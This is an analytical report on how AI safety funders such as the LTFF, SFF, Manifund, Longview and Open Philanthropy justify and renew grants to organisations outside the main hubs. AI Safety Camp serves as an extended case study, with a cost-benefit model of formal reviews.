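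Tan later reported how WhiteBox spent the $12,420 raised through its first application, including about $8,837 on salaries, and linked to a separate retrospective on the first group of participants. Araujo did not add his own assessment to the discussion.

WhiteBox asked for $136,240 in its second Manifund application but raised $2,005, from 14 donations. The LTFF then gave another $93,200, bringing its two grants to more than ten times what WhiteBox raised through both Manifund applications. The LTFF's database gives only a short project summary for each grant, so the most detailed public reasoning about WhiteBox comes from someone who supplied a small part of its money.

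### A national organisation for Germany

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) drew many more comments than WhiteBox, but the commenters scrutinised it less. Its director, Jessica Pu Wang, wanted to build a national organisation that would bring people into AI safety and support local groups. The Manifund proposal, *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, argued that few Germans were in a position to influence advanced AI, although the country had the EU's highest share of master's degrees in science and technical subjects.

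In early 2026 supporters wrote mostly about Wang herself. Steimke, a community manager in Zurich with more than seven years' experience in this kind of work, considered the team one of the strongest predictors of success and had found Wang consistently impressive. Hinchcliffe had known her for some time and praised her clear thinking and how she responded to feedback, without giving examples. Braun, an AI safety researcher, became optimistic after talking to her. Muehlhaeuser mentioned her drive, her team and her coordination with other groups.

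Müller, who helps run a group in Groningen, was very impressed that one of Wang's colleagues had already worked on AI Safety Saarland, a local group.

Others focused on what Germany lacked. Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin who had also had a call with Wang, thought events such as a German AI safety day were hard to organise without a national body. Mannhart, a local organiser, called SAIGE probably the best project of its kind in the country. Vazquez Nuñez, a researcher, said some people left Germany to work on AI safety, while many others stayed and chose a different career.

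These commenters know the German scene far better than a regrantor in Berkeley would. Habryka lacked this kind of local knowledge about Moscow, as did Parikh about Japan. But some of the commenters had ties to the project. Braun had volunteered as a speaker and mentor, and Wang credited Hinchcliffe with bringing her into AI safety. Hinchcliffe also told Manifund that people who wanted to upvote and comment were having trouble creating accounts, so at least some supporters came to the site specifically to back her. Their comments are closer to an applicant's references than to an independent assessment.

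According to Wang, registrations for SAIGE's launch event rose from 148 to 194, and 43 professionals and 22 people looking for mentors applied to its programmes. These figures show that people were interested before SAIGE had much money, but not whether anyone learned anything or changed careers.

By spring SAIGE had raised $89,201 on Manifund. About 90% came from a single $80,000 donation, and the transaction list on Wang's profile does not name the donor. Austin Chen, a regrantor who also helps run Manifund, gave $5,000, and Braun and Muehlhaeuser gave $50 each. The comments therefore reveal a lot about SAIGE's reputation but little about why it got most of its money.

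SAIGE has since run a three-month online incubator and plans a residential fellowship in Berlin, according to *Jessica Pu Wang*, a profile by Foresight Institute, which also supports her. Wang had not posted any results from the incubator in her Manifund comments by late September 2026.

### Grants without comments, and comments without grants

Donors on Manifund don't always explain their grants. In its application, *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, AI Safety Asia asked for at least $60,000 to bring ministers and technical experts together at the summit to plan how governments would respond to an AI crisis. In late January 2026, a donor listed as JueYan Zhang / AISTOF offered $100,000, the most the organisation could use. About twelve hours later, nobody had posted a reason for the offer on the application page. Zhang may have investigated privately, but the public could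 see much more of the reasoning behind the $12,000 for Manila.

AI Safety Asia aimed to develop three or four concrete proposals with governments or institutions, and to get a senior decision-maker's support for at least one. An outsider could check whether it succeeded by asking the participants.

Neel Nanda, a regrantor and interpretability researcher, asked on Manifund why the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a small, new organisation in Paris, was attempting advocacy, research and training all at once. Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, replied that the training drew on two years of experience, the research needed few people, and more than 15 volunteers were helping. He said CeSIA could drop activities if it became overstretched. A would-be donor later complained about the high minimum and short deadline, which suggests that CeSIA's fundraising campaign closed without reaching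 its minimum.

Nanda's question suggests one reason for hesitation, but donors who decide against a project don't have to say so. The failed application and the reply remain public, whereas the LTFF didn't publish a list of the applications it rejected.

The regranting programme has no regional total either. Manifund lists 146 grants from its 2025 budget by title, date and amount. The few titles that mention Europe or Asia include Chen's $5,000 grant for SAIGE, $502 for travel from China to a conference, and $600 for presenting a poster in Tokyo. Most titles give no location, and larger campaigns such as AI Safety Camp's have participants in many countries.

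### Longview's public fund

Donors to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund leave grant decisions to professional grantmakers. The fund made six grants in 2025. If those grants used all of the $1.5 million donors contributed that year, they averaged $250,000, about 20 times Araujo's grant to WhiteBox.

Longview assesses projects mainly by how much they would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and applies two more tests to grants from the public fund. Its summary of the year does not show how any grantee performed against these criteria. Longview's only comment about Europe was that its policy grantees had worked to shape the governance of advanced AI there and in the United States. Their activities included preparing people for government jobs and arranging discussions about AI and arms control between the United States and China.

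That shows the fund cared about European policy, but not how many of the six grantees worked on Europe, whether they lived there, or why Longview preferred them to a think tank in Warsaw or Geneva.

Longview argues that it can support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects by sending reports on its private funds only to donors. The public fund's $1.5 million was less than 3% of the money Longview directed in 2025, so even a complete public report on that fund would cover little of Longview's giving.

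### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund is a useful comparison because its grantees are in Europe and it chooses many of them through open calls. But its aims differ from AI safety funders' aims, so a low success rate for AI safety groups would be weak evidence about their quality.

The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in new funding in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). One call, for projects that would hold people accountable for misusing AI in Europe, attracted 325 proposals, about three quarters from social justice organisations and the rest from technology groups. The fund approved 15, or roughly one in 22. In SFF's 2025 round, about three in four succeeded, but most applicants in that round had already persuaded a speculator to support them.

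The 15 projects covered subjects such as workers' rights, environmental damage from data centres, and AI profiling of black and migrant communities. The fund said it had looked for organisations with diverse, complementary approaches, so it could presumably reject a good proposal because another grantee already covered the same problem. An LTFF manager comparing each application with a break-even grant would be less likely to reject it for that reason.

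The fund's account explains its overall selection better than any single choice. The fund described the kinds of work it wanted and gave examples of winners, but it gave no scores and did not explain why it preferred one labour-rights group to another. The 310 unsuccessful applicants would learn from this that competition was intense, but not what they could have done better.

The fund also gives some organisations unrestricted money for their core work, so they can change their plans when politics changes. This funding helped The Good Lobby Italia set up a coalition of digital rights groups, which now works on joint research and policy priorities. Many of the grantees' court victories in 2025 took years of work. For grants like these, comparing results with the original plan, as one can for WhiteBox, could penalise a group for adapting sensibly. A useful report would have to explain both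 what the group achieved and why its plan changed.

Grantees can apply for smaller sums too. Several shared a €10,000 fund to respond to problems such as AI-powered surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary, and 29 requested €5,000 grants for learning, development and wellbeing. The pooled fund also brings grantees together in person, which gives its staff chances to learn about them that a grantmaker in California rarely has.

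### Which reasons an outsider can check

Of the three funders, only Manifund lets an outsider follow an individual decision from the application to the grantee's later reports, and only if the donor wrote something about it. With WhiteBox, a reader can see what Araujo knew, what worried him and how the founders' goals changed. The other two funders' 2025 summaries let a reader check whether grants fit a broad strategy, but not whether the evidence for a particular grantee was good.

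Manifund's comments still leave out what people said on private calls, and commenters may hesitate to criticise founders they expect to meet again. But publicity can help grantees. Jesse Hoogland, whose research group received its first funding through Manifund, told Richardson that the group probably raised more money because other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why. WhiteBox received its first LTFF grant a few months after Araujo's grant, though neither funder has said whether his comment influenced the decision.

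Manifund has recommended that people whose grants are unsuitable for publication go to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead of using its public system. The reasons for funding them are much harder to check there.

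## AI Safety Camp: one programme judged by several funders

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams, each with its own research project. The early camps combined several weeks of online work with a residential stay in Europe. The organisers moved the fourth camp online when the pandemic began, and recent teams have worked remotely and part-time for about three months. The organisers say the camp serves researchers outside the Bay Area and London. Grantmakers, organisers and former participants have argued about the camp in public, so outsiders can follow about seven years of funding decisions on a programme outside those two hubs.

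### Four grants from the LTFF

Johannes Heidecke, the main organiser of the second camp, asked the LTFF for $25,000 towards the third, a nine-day camp near Madrid in April 2019. He argued that established researchers had too little time to supervise many newcomers, and that the camp made efficient use of the time they had. He also said that the organisers sent participants questionnaires straight after each camp and at regular intervals later.

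Habryka explained the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's report for that round. Past participants had told him broadly good things about the camp, and the material he had seen suggested that it taught rigorous reasoning. However, he was not sure he had seen any significant results, perhaps because he had become less connected to the European community. He was keener to fund the camp because Europeans had few chances to work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). But he thought the camp might become the main centre for this work in Europe, and that a bad camp could then do lasting damage.

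Habryka also worried about conflicts at the camp, because reviews of earlier camps suggested that they had hurt many participants. Nicole Ross, who worked on another grant programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had also considered funding the camp. She feared that talented participants might leave with a low opinion of the field, and that the organisers might have to deal with problems as serious as sexual harassment. Habryka recommended the grant because the camp was cheap compared with its likely benefits, but he wanted to engage "a fair bit more" with the organisers before recommending a renewal.

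The fund renewed the grant in its next round, in August 2019. Habryka's published reasoning, reprinted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), mentions no such engagement. He was more uncertain about this grant than any other he recommended that round, mainly because he had received little evidence about either of the last two camps. One of those was presumably the Madrid camp that the fund had just paid for. He had seen on the camp's website that everyone at the second camp had produced a paper, some code or something similar, but no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on any of it. He suspected that participants got too little mentoring. He cited no answers to the questionnaires Heidecke had described.

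In November 2019, the fund gave another $29,000 for the fifth camp. Habryka (2019) wrote that the managers had not had time to explain that round's grants in their usual detail.

Habryka looked more closely before the fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021. By then he considered the fund the camp's "most central and reliable funder". He surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed substantial harm. Everyone he contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. He still thought the mentoring was weak and had barely improved. But he had come to believe that newcomers badly wanted such events, and he knew of few others, so he did not expect a better camp to appear if this one closed.

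Habryka had much better evidence than in 2019, but it probably favoured the camp because he sought out alumni who had succeeded. He did not publish how many people he surveyed, and he described talking to participants rather than to the organisers he had wanted to know better. His new reasons did not include the shortage of opportunities in Europe, which had helped to justify the first grant.

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a later funding application on Manifund, co-founder Remmelt Ellen named the third camp, held near Madrid, and the fourth as the worst so far. He had been burnt out during the third, and the organisers had run both on very little money. The LTFF's first grant therefore paid for one of the two camps Ellen considers the weakest, and the fund renewed its support within months without knowing much about how that camp had gone. Even so, JJ Hepburn, who attended the third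 camp, estimated that AI Safety Camp had brought forward his full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Another participant met people at the third camp with whom he later surveyed researchers about AI risk.

### Two refusals

The camp's finances worsened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. They could no longer pay the staff, so Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who had started the first camp, ran the ninth as volunteers.

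They had also begun letting anyone propose a project. Those whose proposals they accepted became "research leads", who chose their own teams and worked alongside them. This let the camp grow without competing for well-known mentors. For the ninth camp, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. Ellen and Linsefors admitted they would have been more selective with more time.

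In 2024 Habryka explained why he had recommended that the LTFF not fund the camp, referring to what he thought was the 2023 online edition. Because the new format depended so much on the research leads, he had mostly evaluated them and their teams directly. He was unexcited about almost all of them and found them markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still felt good about the fund's earlier grants, but did not think he could learn much from the results of past camps about one with such different leaders and plans.

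Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. The organisers accept any project that meets a minimum standard, so she expected any reader to find most of the list unimpressive, and different readers to disagree about which projects were good. She also thought that many people would learn more from working on a mediocre project than from working alone. These are reasons to think the programme can train people well even with a weak list, but they do not rebut Habryka's claim that the list had become worse.

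His opinion may also have counted twice. Ellen wrote that the same evaluator had assessed the camp for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the organisers' reply to Habryka suggests he was that evaluator. Both funders' lack of enthusiasm might therefore have reflected one person's judgement.

Open Philanthropy's refusal is harder to assess. Ellen first said that the camp had mostly not applied because it did not fit the funder's programmes. In early 2023 it did submit a short application to replace money from FTX, but the application failed. Ellen thought his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had probably not helped. By then, Linsefors was preparing an application to the capacity-building call.

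Ellen has also supported Stop AI, a protest group. A former participant who had founded AI Safety Hungary argued in a post that Ellen's public positions would make it "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated the camp, replied that involvement in the protests had played no part in the decision, and that the team would be quite unlikely to treat such involvement on its own as a significant factor for a talent programme. The former participant then added a note to the post pointing to this correction.

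The reply did not give the actual reasons. Staff may have doubted the research leads, as Habryka did, or the organisers' judgement, or the value of another introductory programme. They were willing to fund some work that began at the camp, since Ellen's application lists a $200,000 Open Philanthropy grant to a policy project from the eighth edition.

### What Arb Research counted

The organisers paid Arb Research, a small research company, to assess the camp's impact. Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on his draft. Holton and Yagudin also named Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp had produced.

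Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 responses, a rate of about 10%. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three were online, so the career data cover none of the early residential camps.

Holton and Yagudin first looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-on work. They found 21. They then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In their estimate, a "new researcher" means someone like these eight. One publication was enough to qualify, regardless of the quality of the person's research.

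From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of future participants would become new researchers, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another 8 called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp did not change the course of anyone who didn't respond, those four would be only 1.6% of all participants.

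The table shows the cost per new researcher for 100 participants a year, at the smallest and largest budgets the organisers had proposed. Holton and Yagudin calculated the first two rows, and the third applies the same method to the 1.6% figure.

| Share who become new researchers | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | about $37,000 | about $187,000 |

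The organisers quoted a range of $12,000 to $30,000 when they asked for donations, and the assessment's summary gives the same range. That range pairs the small budget with the lower rate and the large budget with the higher rate, which assumes that a more expensive camp works better. Using every combination of budget and rate gives a range of $6,000 to $60,000. Even that may be too narrow, because eight cases out of 101 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

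Arb had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's costs with those of LTFF "upskilling" grants. These grants pay people to study and practise AI safety research, and cost about $53,000 for a year. Holton and Yagudin argued that even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the camp would cost a similar amount or less per new researcher. They acknowledged that the two kinds of support help people at different stages. The camp's figure also leaves out later spending by other funders on the same person. For example, one project from the sixth camp went on to receive $125,000 from the LTFF.

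The method therefore shows that some people began publishing after the camp, and that a few of them had no obvious earlier start in research, but it does not show the camp's counterfactual impact. Holton and Yagudin warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field anyway. Removing experienced researchers from the count doesn't solve this, since a motivated beginner might have found another route. The organisers could have asked Arb to follow rejected applicants as well. They receive over 200 applications in a typical year, so there would have been plenty.

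Other training programmes have the same gap in their evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships. In January 2024, the dataset's compiler asked for someone to work out how many of these alumni would have entered the field without the fellowships. The paper found no sign that anyone had. MATS surveyed its own alumni and 46% responded, but the survey also had no comparison group.

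Readers of the camp's appeal for donations disagreed about how far to trust Arb. One argued that people rarely publish strong criticism of whoever pays them, even for a single job. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation partly to test their own beliefs. Another objection was that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so the number of new researchers matters less than what the best of them achieve.

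### Small donors and a return to SFF

Private donors kept the camp going after the refusals. For the tenth edition, in 2025, the organisers raised $65,500 on Manifund, after asking Manifund's staff to extend the deadline by two weeks, and $7,500 from other private donors. SFF's speculators gave $30,000, but the camp got nothing from SFF's main round. According to Ellen, the feedback included strong encouragement from someone who believed in the project and a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that funding had become scarcer. The camp received 405 applications that year, 65% more than the year before.

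For the eleventh edition, planned for 2026, the organisers asked for up to $300,000. They said that $40,000 would cover 25 projects and that $70,000 would let them hire a third organiser and run 35. Most of any money above that would pay for participants' stipends. The appeal raised $45,115. Linsefors was stepping back because she was tired of organising, although she still thought the camp was great.

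The largest donation explained in the comments was $5,500 from Lucius Bushnaq. He joined the sixth camp and continued his camp project for two years, first with LTFF grants and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought that without the camp he might never have worked in the field. Many of the other enthusiastic comments came from alumni, and people who found the camp useless had little reason to visit the page.

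Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to signal support, relying mostly on what he had read online. He was reluctant to support projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. He and another donor were puzzled that other funders were not more interested. The founder of AI Safety Hungary had warned that donors could hold back because others had, without anyone really knowing why.

SFF supported the camp in its 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records $200,000 from Tallinn, with $90,000 given outright and $110,000 pledged as matching funds. The $90,000 alone is more than the LTFF's largest grant to the camp. If the pledge matches donations one to one, the organisers would have to raise $110,000 to claim all of it, more than twice what they raised on Manifund for the eleventh edition.

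The camp's format had not obviously changed since SFF's main round turned it down, so the new recommenders may simply have liked it more. The grant's stated purpose, general support, doesn't show what persuaded them. The LTFF, the camp's most reliable funder in its early years, has been closed since August 2026.

### Were the funders right to refuse?

The camp that a grantmaker had to judge in 2023 differed from the ones that had done well. Habryka's main worry in 2019 and 2021 had been weak mentoring, and the new format relied even less on experienced mentors. Arb tracked people from camps held before this change. Habryka's 2021 argument that few similar programmes existed was also out of date. Ellen acknowledged in his application for the eleventh edition that there were now many, and that the field needed money for salaries and people to manage organisations more than it needed new recruits.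 A funder with little money could reasonably prefer a more selective programme, especially when nobody had shown how many of the camp's successful alumni had needed the camp to succeed.

Even some of the camp's apparent successes are disputed. The organisers' list of jobs that alumni later took includes one at OpenAI and several at other leading AI companies. Ellen considers jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and suggested that this might be a reason not to donate to the camp.

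Yet the research leads' projects may be a poor guide to what participants gain. In August 2019 Habryka was more uncertain about the camp than about any other grant he recommended, but he later felt good about the fund's grants to it. The organisers counted six alumni working at Apollo Research, including both of its co-founders. Linsefors argued that selective programmes like MATS inevitably miss some promising people, and that some of the camp's participants later got into MATS. Part of the case for the first grant had been that the camp might be the easiest way into the field for people outside the hubs, but neither Habryka's explanation nor Open Philanthropy's short reply mentioned these people.

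The camp's low cost is the best argument that the funders missed something. Holton and Yagudin assumed that a $53,000 upskilling grant always creates one new researcher. On that assumption, a $60,000 camp with 100 participants would match the grant per dollar if it created 1.1 researchers of similar quality, which is fewer than even the survey's 1.6% rate implies. A $300,000 camp would need to create 5.7. The published evidence gave funders good reason to refuse the expensive version, with stipends for everyone, but less reason to refuse the cheap one.

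## How often renewals followed a formal review

Habryka surveyed AI Safety Camp's past participants before its 2021 grant, a step the main funders have rarely taken in public. The count below covers six pairs of consecutive grants, each pair from one funder to one non-hub grantee. The camp's 2021 grant is the only one of the six later grants for which the funder cited results it had assessed. That assessment was still not a formal review, because Habryka's published reasoning included no criteria for the camp to meet.

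### Six pairs of grants

A later grant counts as citing assessed results if the funder gathered and reported evidence of what the grantee's funded work had achieved. A weaker code covers documents that mention the earlier grant or programme without such evidence. The remaining documents mention neither the earlier grant nor the programme.

| Funder and grantee | Earlier grant | Later grant | Public document for the later grant |
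|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, AI Safety Camp | $25,000, April 2019 | August 2019 | Mentions earlier camps only |
| LTFF, AI Safety Camp | August 2019 | $29,000, November 2019 | Too early for results |
| LTFF, AI Safety Camp | $29,000, November 2019 | $85,000, 2021 | Cites assessed results |
| LTFF, Vanessa Kosoy | 2020 | $100,000, 2023 report | Mentions earlier grant only |
| LTFF, WhiteBox Research | $61,460 | $93,200 | Silent |
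| SFF, AI Safety Camp | $30,000 speculation grant | $200,000, 2025 | Silent |

The LTFF cited assessed results for one of its five later grants, mentioned earlier work for two, and mentioned neither for one. It made the fifth within months of a grant that presumably paid for the fourth camp, which did not take place until 2020. SFF made one later grant and did not cite assessed results for it.

No non-hub grantee is confirmed to have received both a first grant and a renewal from Open Philanthropy, so this report gives no renewal rate for it. The best candidate is ML4Good, which received grants of $140,382 and $954,911, but the date of the smaller grant is unconfirmed. If the smaller grant came first, Open Philanthropy increased its support almost sevenfold, and evidence from the first bootcamps would be especially interesting.

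These six pairs can't show what percentage of all renewals followed a formal review. Four involve AI Safety Camp, which has drawn far more public discussion than most grantees. The five LTFF pairs involve eight grants, about 1% of the more than 820 the fund made. Kocherga has no pair because it became financially independent after its 2019 grant.

Private grants could also distort a larger count. If a grantee received three grants and kept the second private, the first and third would look consecutive. This was a small problem in late 2021, when two of 34 grantees asked to stay out of the public report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). It became a larger one over the next 16 months, when 52 grantees made the same request.

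The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 table lists eleven grants to AI Safety Camp and the ten other non-hub recipients. SFF gave the purpose of each as general support and cited no results from earlier rounds, so it did not publicly tie any renewals among the eleven to assessed results.

Nine of the ten other recipients had received speculation grants earlier in the same round, totaling $340,000. The count excludes these because they were advances on the same application. Amplifying AI Safety, for example, had a speculation grant of $30,000 and a final recommendation of $30,000, so the main round added no money.

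The lack of a recorded review is also weak evidence that the LTFF made recent renewals without one, because the fund's database has no place for an assessment of earlier work. For example, before the LTFF gave WhiteBox a second grant, the founders had posted results from their first group of trainees on Manifund, where anyone at the fund could have read them.

### The summer school in Prague

Epistea's Human-Aligned AI Summer School would be a good test of how the LTFF treated a programme it already knew. Listings of the fund's grants show $160,000 for the school in January 2024 and $115,000 in April 2025. Neither amount has been confirmed from the fund's own database, so these two grants are not among the six. In 2022 or early 2023, the fund had also given $110,000 to a summer school in Prague, probably for an earlier edition.

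If all three grants were for the same school, they would form two more pairs. The LTFF's count would then be one out of seven, assuming the later entries are as brief as others in the database. No known assessment was published between January 2024 and April 2025.

The funder had enough time for a formal review between the two grants. The January 2024 grant presumably paid for that summer's school, so at least seven months would have passed between the school and the next award. By then the organisers could have known how many people attended, what the event cost per person, and whether participants had started research projects or jobs.

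The second grant was 28% smaller than the first, but the drop is hard to interpret. The managers may have liked the 2024 school less, or the LTFF may have had less to give. The organisers may also have found another donor, planned a cheaper event or asked for less money.

The Long-Term Future Fund's finances have affected the size of renewals before. In its May 2021 report, the fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. AI Safety Camp's grant in that report was almost three times its previous one. Habryka had better evidence by then, but the fund also had much more money, so the increase alone doesn't show that his opinion of the camp had changed.

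Even a short assessment would help tell these explanations apart. The fund could have stated how much Epistea requested, whether the 2024 school met its aims, and why the new amount was $115,000.

### "Follows our July 2024 support"

Open Philanthropy sometimes uses a stock phrase to acknowledge an earlier grant. A grantee in London is a useful comparison because London is a hub, so distance can't explain a short page about that grantee.

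In *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), Open Philanthropy reported that it recommended £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025 for the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre that supports London's AI safety community and provides facilities for its projects. Open Philanthropy briefly described this work, then wrote that the grant "follows our July 2024 support".

That shows that LISA had received money before, but not how many researchers had used the centre, what they had produced there, or whether LISA had kept to its plans. This pair therefore counts, like Kosoy's, as one that mentions only the earlier grant.

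Open Philanthropy lists two other LISA grants: £563,600 (about $739,000) for general support and £640,000 (about $821,000) for a coworking space. One of them is presumably the July 2024 grant. The March 2025 award was about twice the size of either, and the three total $3.2 million. Open Philanthropy presumably had reasons for such a large increase, but the public page doesn't give any.

The coworking grant also shows that an award that "follows" an earlier grant does not always renew it. Open Philanthropy intended the coworking grant to last two years. If it was the July 2024 grant, the 2025 award came only eight months into that period. Staff would then have been adding general support to a project that still had most of its money, before they could judge how the full two years turned out.

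Open Philanthropy did not give LISA, its London grantee, a noticeably fuller public review than AI Safety Hungary. Its pages on the two are about equally short, although LISA received roughly 73 times as much money in 2025.

### What happens after payment

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has the clearest public rules about what happens after it pays a grant. It checks in with grantees every six months and requires written reports from some foreign organisations, possibly including LISA, a British charity.

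Investigators also score their earlier predictions when a renewal comes up, which is the closest any of the three funders comes to a formal review. Suppose an investigator predicted that at least 30 people would complete a course in Budapest, and 40 did. The prediction is the criterion, and the investigator scores the result against it. This meets the definition of a formal review if the investigator writes down the comparison and the approvers read it before they decide.

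But staff may skip the first stage when a renewal isn't much larger than the previous grant. That is sensible if the check-ins went well, though it means a grantee could receive similar amounts for years while senior staff look less closely than they did at first. LISA's 2025 grant was probably too large an increase for staff to skip the first stage.

The LTFF's requirements are less clear. Habryka had little evidence about recent camps when he recommended AI Safety Camp's second grant, so if the organisers had to send a report, it either had not arrived or contained little. Caleb Parikh later heard about some effects of the workshop in Japan from Conjecture. These cases suggest that information reached fund managers informally, though the fund may also have collected reports that the managers didn't mention.

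The LTFF occasionally held money back. In its May 2021 report, it reserved $26,500 for possible later spending, alongside $1.65 million in grants. A funder can use such a reserve like a milestone payment, releasing it only after the grantee has made progress. But $26,500 is less than 2% of the total, so most grantees that year can't have depended on such reserves for much of their money.

SFF's most visible condition after a recommendation is that recipients with matching pledges must raise money from outside donors by a deadline they chose. ACS Research in Prague had until the end of 2025 to raise $204,000, which Tallinn would match with $306,000, or $1.50 per dollar raised. SaferAI had the same deadline to raise $111,000. AI Safety Camp had until 31 March 2026 to raise $110,000, matched one to one.

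These deadlines have all passed. Meeting one shows that other people were willing to donate, which is some evidence of quality, but it can also reflect a good mailing list or one wealthy supporter. ACS Research could claim its whole pledge without finishing any research projects, and a group with excellent results could lose money because it knew few donors.

The LTFF's successor may provide more information, but EA Funds has promised to explain only a selection of grants in its reports, so a grantee may still have no public assessment of its own. The European AI & Society Fund also reports mostly on its grantees' achievements as a group.

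### What grantees know about their renewals

AI Safety Camp's organisers have given the fullest account of being turned down by a previous funder. They could not tell from SFF's feedback on the tenth edition whether the camp had performed badly.

Habryka's public comments about the LTFF's refusal were more useful because his complaint about the research leads gave the organisers a specific claim to answer. They could have recruited stronger leads if they agreed with him.

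The LTFF may have given WhiteBox's founders detailed comments in private, but people running another training programme in Manila or Jakarta would find it useful to know which results persuaded the fund's managers to give WhiteBox a second grant.

Two well-known organisations, the Talos Network in Brussels and CeSIA in Paris, add little evidence about renewals. Talos's July 2024 grant doesn't by itself show how a renewal went, and it is still unclear whether Talos later sought or received another. CeSIA's failed Manifund campaign was its first request to those donors, so it belongs with refusals of new projects. Accounts from both organisations of any later applications would be valuable because they are larger and more concerned with policy than the grantees in the count.

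### A new application as a review

A funder doesn't need a separate review if the grantee has to apply again and the application covers the same questions. The fund manager can ask what the grantee did with the last grant, contact participants, and compare the new plan with other uses of the money. The LTFF moved from fixed rounds to rolling applications in 2021, as Bergal and colleagues announced in their July report. From then on, grantees could apply when they needed more money and could expect the managers to consider them alongside new applicants.

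From August to December 2021, the fund accepted 54% of the applications that it did not immediately reject. From January 2022 to April 2023, that figure was 50%. Bergal and colleagues also reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications in the later period, which implies that it immediately rejected about a quarter of them.

If previous grantees faced the same odds as other applicants, a second grant meant that the managers had chosen them over many others. Their odds were probably better than average, because the fund had already chosen them once and knew how to contact their references. The fund did not publish their acceptance rate, so it is unclear whether renewal was a serious test, as a rate of 60% would suggest, or nearly automatic unless something had gone wrong, as 98% would suggest.

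The fund's rejection of AI Safety Camp shows that a new application could end a long funding relationship. Habryka mostly judged the people who would lead the next projects, which was a reasonable way to decide whether to fund the new edition. But this kind of assessment can leave out past results. A formal review would have examined what the fund's previous $85,000 had achieved, even if the findings made no difference to the decision.

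Whether a grant went well and whether to renew it can have different answers. A research group in Warsaw might have done excellent work and then lost its best scientist, in which case the funder should praise the old grant and reject the new application. Or a course that failed because its teacher fell ill might deserve another chance. If the funder records only whether it renewed the grant, an outsider will probably misread both cases.

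Applicants also decide which results to put in a new application. A manager who read only WhiteBox's second Manifund application might not have noticed that its main goal had changed. SFF's recommenders change every round, so they are unlikely to notice such a change unless someone gives them the earlier application.

The LTFF's closure creates the same problem for its former grantees. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to the Transformative AI Fund, but that fund has a new team and mainly aims to support individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones. An established annual summer school may struggle to qualify. Its good record with the LTFF may not help it much unless the new staff can see what the old managers learned.

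Some of that knowledge will survive. Parikh is advising the new fund, and other LTFF managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the lead wrote that the managers had shared almost all applications with Lightcone Commons where they had permission. The managers were still considering live applications for part of the remaining money, and might pass promising ones to the new team. But the lead thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and those people's impressions of a grantee are harder to pass on than an application form.

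### When a review costs more than it saves

A formal review takes time from the funder and the grantee, and for a small grant that time can be worth more than preventing the mistakes a review would catch. An invented example shows roughly when a review is worth the time.

Suppose a funder is about to renew a grant and thinks there is a 20% chance that the project is worthless. If it isn't worthless, it is worth 1.5 times as much per dollar as the break-even grant the funder would make instead. A review costs $2,000 in staff time, about what Habryka estimated each LTFF grant cost the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019. The review detects half of the worthless projects but also leads the funder to reject 5% of the good ones.

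For each dollar of the renewal, the review saves 0.2 × 0.5 = $0.10 by preventing bad grants and loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $0.02 through mistaken rejections. The net gain is $0.08 per dollar, so the review pays for itself when the renewal is larger than $2,000 ÷ 0.08 = $25,000.

| Size of renewal | Expected gain from review | Gain after the $2,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $800 | −$1,200 |
| $25,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
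| $115,000 | $9,200 | $7,200 |
| $955,000 | $76,400 | $74,400 |

On these assumptions, a second grant of $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary would be slightly too small to justify a full review. The summer school's $115,000 and ML4Good's $954,911 would both be large enough.

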